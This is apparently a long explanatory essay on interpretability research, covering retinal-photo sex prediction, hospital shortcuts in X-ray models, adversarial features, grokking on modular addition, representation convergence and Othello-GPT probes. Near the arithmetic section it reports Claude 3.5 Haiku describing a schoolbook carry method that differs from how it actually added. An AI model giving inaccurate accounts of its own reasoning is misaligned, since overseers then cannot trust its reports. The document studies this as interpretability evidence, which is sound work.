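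Clinics already know their patients' sex, and Poplin and colleagues were mainly interested in heart disease. They also trained a network to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk score. But age alone gave 0.66, and the network can predict age from the photograph. Adding the network's prediction to the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, weight and smoking status raised the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.73. Only 105 patients in the test had such an event, so that small gain is uncertain.

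### What a heat map can show

To find out which parts of the eye mattered, Poplin and colleagues used a method called soft attention. The network gives each region of the image a weight, and regions with larger weights contribute more to the prediction. A heat map shows these weights. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each task without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% highlighted the vessels. Half also highlighted nonspecific features, such as the border of the image. For blood pressure, 98% highlighted the vessels, which makes medical sense.

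Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues point out in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) that a heat map shows where the useful information is, but not what it is. A map that highlights the optic disc does not show whether the network used the disc's size, shape or color, the sharpness of its edge, or the angles at which vessels leave it. The 2017 maps also had a more basic problem. Poplin and colleagues made them with separate, smaller networks that predicted less well, so the maps may not describe the network that scored 0.97.

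Covering part of the picture is a more direct test. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs, and it classified 82.9% of new ones correctly. They then moved a gray square across 120 photographs and recorded how the prediction changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the center of the macula did in about half. This shows that the network relies on something in those areas, but doesn't identify which features it uses.

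### The search for the cue

Ophthalmologists suggested many explanations, including traces of mascara. One of the more serious ones concerned the X chromosome. Women usually have two, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. Dieck and colleagues tested this on 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and so can't have the patchwork. The network classified 33 of them as female, so it can classify an eye as female without the patchwork. The team also marked the fovea and the optic disc by hand in 15,000 photographs, but their sizes and positions overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. The angles between the vessels looked more promising. Dieck and colleagues taught people to use them in an online quiz, and the 210 people who completed it scored 54% on average.

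Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan predicted sex using a logistic regression on 42 measurements of vessel angles, the optic disc and colors, described in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026). Women's discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc was greener. In 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or older, the regression reached an AUC of about 0.80. The paper compares this with an "accuracy" of 97% for the Google network, but that figure is also an AUC. It still describes the features behind the network's predictions as elusive.

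A network doesn't necessarily use the measurements that predict sex well. To look for what a network does use, Lang and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw each photograph so that it looked the same and the original network still made the same prediction. They then varied the generator's internal settings one at a time and looked for those that changed the prediction. Changing one setting made the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible, and this pushed the prediction toward male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The study's panel of experts suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation, in which case the cue might not hold for other populations. The experts could see some of the other changes that affected the prediction, but couldn't put them into words.

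Delavari and colleagues used heat maps and altered images only to generate hypotheses. When they changed photographs to make their network more confident that an eye was male, thick tubes resembling vessels appeared, and the optic disc became more prominent. From this they listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine appeared in a first set of 100 photographs, and five of those appeared again in a second set of 400. Men had more vessel branches, more branching points, greater total vessel length, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina and a darker area around the disc.

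The difference in the number of branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first set but only 0.27 in the second. Selecting the largest differences from a small sample exaggerates them, as happened when Google chose the best of 50 million search queries for Flu Trends. Delavari and colleagues criticize Yamashita's earlier work for testing about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for this.

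The five differences are small. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the chance of ranking a man and a woman correctly is

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The largest confirmed difference, in branching points, has *d* = 0.30 and so an AUC of 0.58. If all five were independent, their combined *d* would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.55, and the AUC would be 0.65. They aren't independent, since an eye with more branches also has more branching points, so the real figure is probably lower.

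Delavari and colleagues then taught the 26 ophthalmologists the differences in about 15 minutes, using 50 practice pairs with feedback. Their score rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did equally well. The table compares these attempts with the networks. The last column shows each attempt's improvement over chance as a share of the network's.

| Attempt | Score | Network's score | Share matched |
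|---|---|---|---|
| 42 measurements | 80% | 97% (Poplin and colleagues) | 65% |
| Trained ophthalmologists | 66% | 97% (Poplin and colleagues) | 34% |
| Trained ophthalmologists | 66% | 73% (Delavari and colleagues) | 70% |
| Quiz on vessel angles | 54% | 83% (Dieck and colleagues) | 12% |

These shares are rough because the groups used different patients, and they are probably upper limits on how much anyone has explained. The 42 measurements may include differences that the Google network doesn't use. Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants learned everything their network had learned, but there was no control group that practiced on the 50 pairs without being told about the five differences, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

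### Patterns that people cannot see

People may never be able to describe the rest of the cue. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied this possibility with ordinary photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Researchers had known for years that they could make a network classify a dog as a cat by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes often add patterns that occur in real pictures of cats, whereas many had regarded such adversarial examples as glitches.

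"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, adjusted so that its average over all pictures is zero. Let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary alters each picture in the most harmful way that is too slight to see.

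A small color picture consists of 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255. An invented feature adds half of the values and subtracts the other half. If the result averages +500 for cats and −500 for dogs, the feature is useful, with an average *y* × *f*(*x*) of 500. But an adversary who changes every value by one level, each in the most harmful direction, shifts the result by 3,072. The average falls to −2,572, and the feature now indicates the wrong animal. Removing pointed ears, by contrast, would visibly change the picture.

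Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful features of the fragile kind. For each photograph in a set, they picked a new category at random and altered the picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to that category. They then labeled the picture with the new category, so a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

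The new network got 63% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, and 88% on a version of ImageNet with fewer categories. This differs from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks memorized random labels and learned nothing useful. Here the visible content was almost useless for predicting the labels, so the new network had to learn from the alterations. If the alterations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the new one would have learned a pattern that real cats don't have and done no better than chance on normal photographs. Its success means that unaltered pictures of cats contain the pattern too.

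In a second, harsher version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled every image in a category as one fixed other category, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. A network could do well in training by learning what dogs look like and calling them cats, but it would then get every normal dog wrong. The new network still got 44% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs right, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns even when visible ones were available.

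The paper's title claims too much, though, because some adversarial examples are bugs. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't teach a new network anything about normal pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained network. Gabriel Goh objected that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a fragile, useful feature would also cover a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. They accept this but reply that such mixtures couldn't have produced their results, because a network trained on them would fail on normal photographs.

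Other critics question whether the patterns are as alien as they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the fragile features are much less useful to networks trained without labels. This suggests that these features help with a particular kind of task more than they describe the objects in the pictures.

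None of these objections refutes the main result, that a pattern can mean nothing to people and still predict the right answer on new photographs. But the new photographs came from the same collections as the originals, so a pattern produced by how someone collected or processed the pictures would pass the test just as well as one produced by cats.

### When the cue is the hospital

Such accidental patterns can be dangerous in medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

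The reason was that pneumonia was far more common in the training data from Mount Sinai, where 34% of the X-rays showed it, than in the data from the NIH, where 1.2% did. A program that used only the source of each X-ray, and ranked all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, would do well. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the program ranks them correctly and a 25% chance that both come from the same place, in which case it ranks them at random. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test patients.

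Their pneumonia network could have used this shortcut. A similar network, which they trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, where the shortcut doesn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues strengthened the case with an experiment. When they selected patients so that pneumonia was equally common in both sources, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test patients. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common in one source as in the other, the network's score rose on its own test patients and fell in Indiana. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the three sources labeled their X-rays differently.

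The same thing happened on a larger scale early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, some developers trained models on X-rays of children and then applied them to adults, and the models ended up predicting whether the patient was a child. Other models had learned to tell whether the patient was lying down, as sicker patients often are. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that COVID-19 models were highly accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. Slides from a talk published by the National Academies describe models that relied on medical devices and on the markers technicians use to label the left and right sides of the body.

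Heat maps are quite good at catching that last kind of shortcut, because a bright spot on a marker in the corner can't be a sign of disease. They are less helpful when the cue is spread over the whole image. Lang and colleagues found that the exposure of an X-ray affected whether a network classified it as abnormal. Their panel attributed this to hospitals often using portable machines, which produce images of more variable quality, for sicker patients. The guess about mascara in the retinal photographs is more plausible given a result from photographs of the outside of the eye, where adding eyeliner made a network more likely to predict low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the network also associated eyeliner with women.

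### Why a test score cannot tell them apart

A randomly chosen test set shares the accidental patterns of the training set. If Mount Sinai's X-rays have a recognizable look and more pneumonia in the training set, they will in the test set too. A high score shows that some pattern connects images to answers in this collection, but not whether the pattern comes from the lungs or the machine. A larger test set from the same hospitals would only make the score more precise. To find the source of the pattern, researchers have to break the link between the disease and the machine, for example by testing at another hospital, balancing the data as Zech and colleagues did, or editing the image.

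Poplin and colleagues tested their network on two groups of patients, but both came from the same sources as the training data. Other groups have since predicted sex from retinal photographs in other populations. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, reached an AUC of 0.94 in Singapore with their own networks. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, ran the harder test of moving a single network to a new hospital, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy at the new hospital was only 69.4% for patients with a diseased fovea, which suggests that the network had been using the fovea.

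Some evidence also suggests that the cue is at least partly anatomical. Women's retinas are thinner than men's even after allowing for the length of the eye, according to *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) predicted sex in a mixed group of eye patients with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which show thickness directly. In UK Biobank, the camera itself is unlikely to be the cue, because the study photographed men and women with the same model of camera. But eyelashes, makeup or other differences between men and women could still be.

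## Modular addition: a small network taken apart

Nobody can fully describe what the retinal networks learned, but researchers have come much closer with a small network that does modular addition. The task has no noise and fewer than 13,000 possible inputs. Mathematicians also understood it long before neural networks existed, so the researchers had some idea of what a solution might look like.

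If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1. The sum is 13, but a clock starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Any other positive whole number can take the place of 12.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. By the dimensions they give, it had about 227,000 parameters. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, or about 3,830. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

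The network soon got every training sum right, while its accuracy on the other sums stayed low. At that point it had only memorized the answers. But Nanda and colleagues kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such late jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

### Turning numbers into angles

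Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained network puts the numbers on circles and adds them by adding angles. The angle for a number *a* is

angle = 360° × *k* × *a*/113

where *k*, the frequency, is the number of times the points go around the circle between 0 and 113. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.

An ordinary clock shows how this works, with 30 degrees for each hour. The number 10 becomes 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866. The number 3 becomes 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

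cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B* = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* × cos *B* + cos *A* × sin *B* = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock. No step subtracts 12, because going around the circle has the same effect.

The last step gives every possible answer a score. For an answer with angle *C*, the score is

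cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) × cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) × sin *C*

The answer 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, the highest possible. Its neighbors, 12 and 2, each score 0.866. The answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the points are so close together that the best wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer can come close on only some of them. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

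### Evidence from removing frequencies

Any method that adds correctly would produce the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the network's representation of the numbers, and later layers made significant use of only five. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. A sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

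Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues then used the same interventions to explain the late jump. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. The trigonometric method formed gradually between then and about pass 9,400, but performance on unseen sums barely changed. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, then removed the memorized answers because they required larger parameters than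 the trigonometric method, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

These networks didn't grok at all without weight decay or a similar precaution, whereas the image networks of Zhang and colleagues did nearly as well without weight decay. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a good test of this explanation. If the two solutions compete under weight decay, a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing when it continues training on too few examples. Vikrant Varma and colleagues predicted this in 2023 and then observed it.

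### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used another method. They called the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all give 1. Their halfway points lie at different distances from the center but in the same direction, midway between 12 and 1. Every answer has its own line through the center, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza.

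The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10, because their halfway point is the center, which lies on every line. No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got them all right.

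The design of the network largely determines which method it learns. The Clock multiplies cosines and sines, which can be done by attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a fixed version in varying proportions. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, and those with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention before they switched to the Clock. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of deeper networks did. Breiman's Rashomon effect therefore occurs even when every model is perfectly accurate.

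Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two designs learn different methods. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and trained hundreds more. In both designs, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, the shape that halfway points produce. The researchers conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side rather than blended, formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

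McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give a more abstract description of all these networks in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare each frequency to a remainder. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency narrows down the answer similarly but less precisely, so a few together are enough to identify it. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fit this prediction well.

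Researchers still disagree about the middle step in the best-understood network, but they agree that cosine waves pick out the answer. Whether these networks learn the same thing depends on how detailed the description is. An engineer would want the detailed description because the Pizza, unlike the Clock, is weak on numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle.

### Networks simple enough to solve on paper

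In 2023, Andrey Gromov wrote down parameters that solve the task, but he didn't analyze whether training would find them, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how training finds such parameters in a two-layer network without attention. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. Each frequency grows independently of the others, and it grows faster if it starts out stronger and better aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing connections. Eventually one frequency dominates each neuron, and the random starting values determine which one.

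A single neuron's output is too noisy to identify the answer. With enough neurons, most of the noise cancels, and He and colleagues proved what remains. For the sum 5 + 9 modulo 23, the scores are proportional to these numbers:

| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 10.5 |
| 10 (twice 5) and 18 (twice 9) | 4.75 |
| Every other number | −1 |

The proof assumes that the neurons square their inputs and that the frequencies and starting angles are evenly spread. He and colleagues instead trained their networks with neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. When they switched the trained neurons to squaring, accuracy stayed perfect, so the first assumption probably does little harm.

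*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a deeper problem with this kind of theory. The fact that frequencies can solve the task doesn't explain why training on these particular examples produces them. An analysis that describes the parameters as frequencies from the start has partly assumed the answer. The paper instead tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data.

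*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) studies a network for which algebra alone determines what it can learn. The network receives the two numbers already placed on a circle, as complex numbers *u* and *v*, and each neuron raises a weighted sum of them to a fixed power. Squaring the sum can produce only terms in *u*², *uv* and *v*². Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, so *uv* is the term addition needs. Cubing the sum produces terms in *u*³, *u*²*v*, *uv*² and *v*³ but not *uv*, so a cubing network can't learn addition or even memorize the training sums, however wide it is.

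The algebra predicted the outcome of 584 of 585 training runs on 39 tasks, and the one exception succeeded when trained for longer. The networks either learned a task almost at once or failed completely, and none grokked. Kam and colleagues call the model exactly solvable, but this describes what the network can represent, not how it trains. The circle is also a piece of domain theory that Nanda's network had to learn during training.

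They connected this to ordinary networks by passing the input through a narrow layer. With a width of 1 or 2, the network couldn't fit its training sums. With 4 or 8, it memorized them but never generalized. With 16, it grokked after a delay of 15,000 steps, and with 128 the delay was about 5,000. Generalizing took more capacity than memorizing here, although one might expect a smaller network to be forced to find the rule.

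### Do large models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the internal representations of large networks are becoming more alike, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text. Pictures and captions come from the same world, so models that predict either well should arrive at a similar statistical model of that world. Fewer representations also work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

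Huh and colleagues compared two models by checking which items each one treats as similar. For a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption, for example, they would find the ten photographs closest to it in the vision model's representation and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model's. If two of those captions belonged to photographs on the first list, the score would be 0.2. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also scored higher with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

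Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) show in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this evidence depends on the size of the collection. One pair of models scored 0.135 on the original test, which used 1,024 pictures, but only 0.008 when neighbors could come from 15 million. Both models may match a car to the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model matches it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. A larger collection makes the test stricter, but pairs of vision models still scored high, so the drop reflects a real difference between pictures and text. Among newer language models, the better ones also no longer matched vision models more closely.

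Other studies from 2026 narrow the claim further. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the similarity measures for network size, which removes most of the evidence that models share an overall arrangement, though they still match on close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of vision and language models and finds that the trend toward greater similarity in larger models weakens when the test also requires distances to match. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares trained language models with ones that have random parameters, a simple control that more studies should use. By one common measure, the random models had a similarity of 0.864 and the trained ones only 0.612, so some of the resemblance between trained models must come from their shared design.

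The best recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from an intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal numbers that makes the model most likely to produce that word. A single rotation roughly lines up these directions in one model with those in another. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to one region of a picture inside a vision-language model, that model named the new object, but only in that region. This shows that the shared directions affect behavior, which similarity scores can't establish. But the second model had also learned from text, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained only on pictures.

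Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't prove that they represent the world correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't determine what a representation is about. Two networks trained on the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH might agree closely because both had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from.

### The case for fractured representations

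Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that even a network with perfect outputs can be badly organized internally. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each network computes a color for every position in a picture. In one that draws a skull, changing a single parameter might open the mouth without changing the rest of the face. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull. It produced an almost identical picture, but changing its parameters distorted the skull in ways that made little sense. They called its representation fractured, because it computes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled, because it mixes features that should be independent.

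A network that learns one picture has little reason to find rules that work for others, so it is unclear how far this extends to models trained on billions of examples. Two papers from 2026 measure something related. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, compare the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. If the network represents shape independently of color, the two are parallel and their similarity is 1. For a simple network they derived an exact formula for where training ends:

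final similarity = (1 − √(*x* × *y*))/(1 + √(*x* × *y*))

Here *x* measures how much shape and color are mixed in the inputs, and *y* measures how much they are mixed in the correct answers. With *x* = 0.25 and *y* = 0.04, the similarity is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. If either is zero, the similarity is a perfect 1. So whether such a network keeps the two concepts separate depends on its data and its task. The formula doesn't cover deep image networks. In one such network, the similarity rose and fell during training and leveled off well below 1, which suggests some entanglement.

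In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found much tidier representations in seven language models. They approximated each model's representations with an equation that combines a vector for each item with a vector for its position. When they fitted the equation only to sentences in which *scientist* was not the subject, the equation still worked for sentences in which *scientist* was the subject. It should have failed if the model were badly fractured, because such a model would need a separate code for each combination of item and position. The tests of large models therefore favor neither extreme.

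### Arithmetic in language models

Arithmetic was one of McCoy and colleagues' four subjects. A model that only added the vectors for the numbers in 4 − 7 would get the same result for 7 − 4. If the vectors also encode position, the model can distinguish the two problems, in the simplest case as the pairs (4, 7) and (7, 4). This doesn't explain how the model subtracts.

Circles appear in language models too. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that they represent the numbers up to 99 roughly as a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit. Interventions showed that the models use the helix to add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that they use the Clock method. But the researchers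 couldn't determine exactly how the neurons combine the two numbers, which is also the disputed step in the small networks.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had given a different account of some of the same models in 2024. They found a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. One neuron might respond when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and another when a number has a certain remainder. Each makes some answers slightly more likely, and together they usually make the right answer the most likely. The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that detects a last digit could be reading the circle with period 10. McCracken and colleagues' idea of combining rough remainders is close to both.

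Researchers at Anthropic used a method related to sparse autoencoders to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features put the sum at about 92. Another determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

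The model had probably learned that explanation from the many texts that teach people to add, while its actual method developed separately during training. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what it computes, even when both lead to the right answer. Checking such a description requires interventions like those Nanda and colleagues used, but their analysis took a great deal of manual work for a one-layer network trained on one task. Researchers have traced only a small share of what language models do, even in arithmetic.

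## Othello, street maps and planetary orbits: does a model learn the world behind its data?

The adding networks had a single rule to learn, and researchers could check them on every possible input. Most models train on records of some larger process, such as players moving discs or planets circling a star. A model that predicts these records well may have learned the process itself, or only rules that imitate its results. In the first case, researchers say it has a world model. They look for world models mostly in games, maps and physics, where they already know the true process.

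### A network that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. A player has to know the current color of the discs to tell which moves are legal, and a disc may change color many times in a game.

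Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. The model treats each game as a sentence of up to 60 words, and each word names the square where a player put a disc. Nothing in the data shows that there is a board, that D5 is next to D6 or that discs have colors. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

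Memorization can't explain this. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves. When Li and colleagues removed all the training games that opened with one of them, C5, and retrained the network, it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers ran Othello-GPT on many games and recorded the 512 numbers each layer produced after each move, along with the true board. For every square, they then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "black", "white" or "empty" from those numbers. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while probes with one extra layer of neurons got only 1.7% wrong.

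Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. To see why the colors were harder, let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

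color = *m* × *t*

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product. A linear probe can still recognize empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total, and guess the color of the rest. That would give a score of about 76%, and Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

"Mine" and "yours" suit the game, because the rules are the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for these labels work even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also supports the idea that they learn the board.

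### What a probe can prove

A probe can score well even if the network has not computed the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct it from a plain copy of the moves. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of treating a probe's success as proof that the network did the computation. They re-examined networks that estimate a quantity from noisy signals. Earlier researchers had concluded that these networks represent probabilities, because the right probabilities could be recovered from their internal numbers. Kalburge and Lengyel also tested how much of the original signals the networks preserved, and concluded that the networks had mostly reformatted their inputs.

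Several controls reduce this risk. One is to run the same probes on an untrained network. When Li and colleagues did this, the larger probes got about 25% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the trained network. Another is to keep the probe weak. A weighted sum of the moves can't determine which discs have changed color, so the success of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes means that the network had already computed those changes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the probe on random labels. If it learns those about as easily as the real ones, its score on the real ones is little evidence of what the network has learned.

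None of these controls shows that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a different color for one disc, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted both missing and illegal moves. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06. This is the best evidence that the network uses the board information, since it can't have memorized what follows a position that never occurs. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the internal numbers.

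Changing one square tests only a small part of a representation. McCoy and colleagues replaced whole representations in language models with ones computed from their equation, and the models' behavior hardly changed. This is a stricter test, because the behavior should change if the equation leaves out anything important.

Researchers also have to choose what to look for, and what seems sensible to them may not suit the network, as with black and white in Othello. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone probing for distance would conclude that the network represents it nonlinearly. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, so that may be the more natural quantity to represent.

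### A board computed from many small rules

A person would find the current board by replaying the game, one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to replay up to 60 moves this way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the model instead combines many rules about small parts of the board. One rule is roughly that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who just moved. The rule ignores who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

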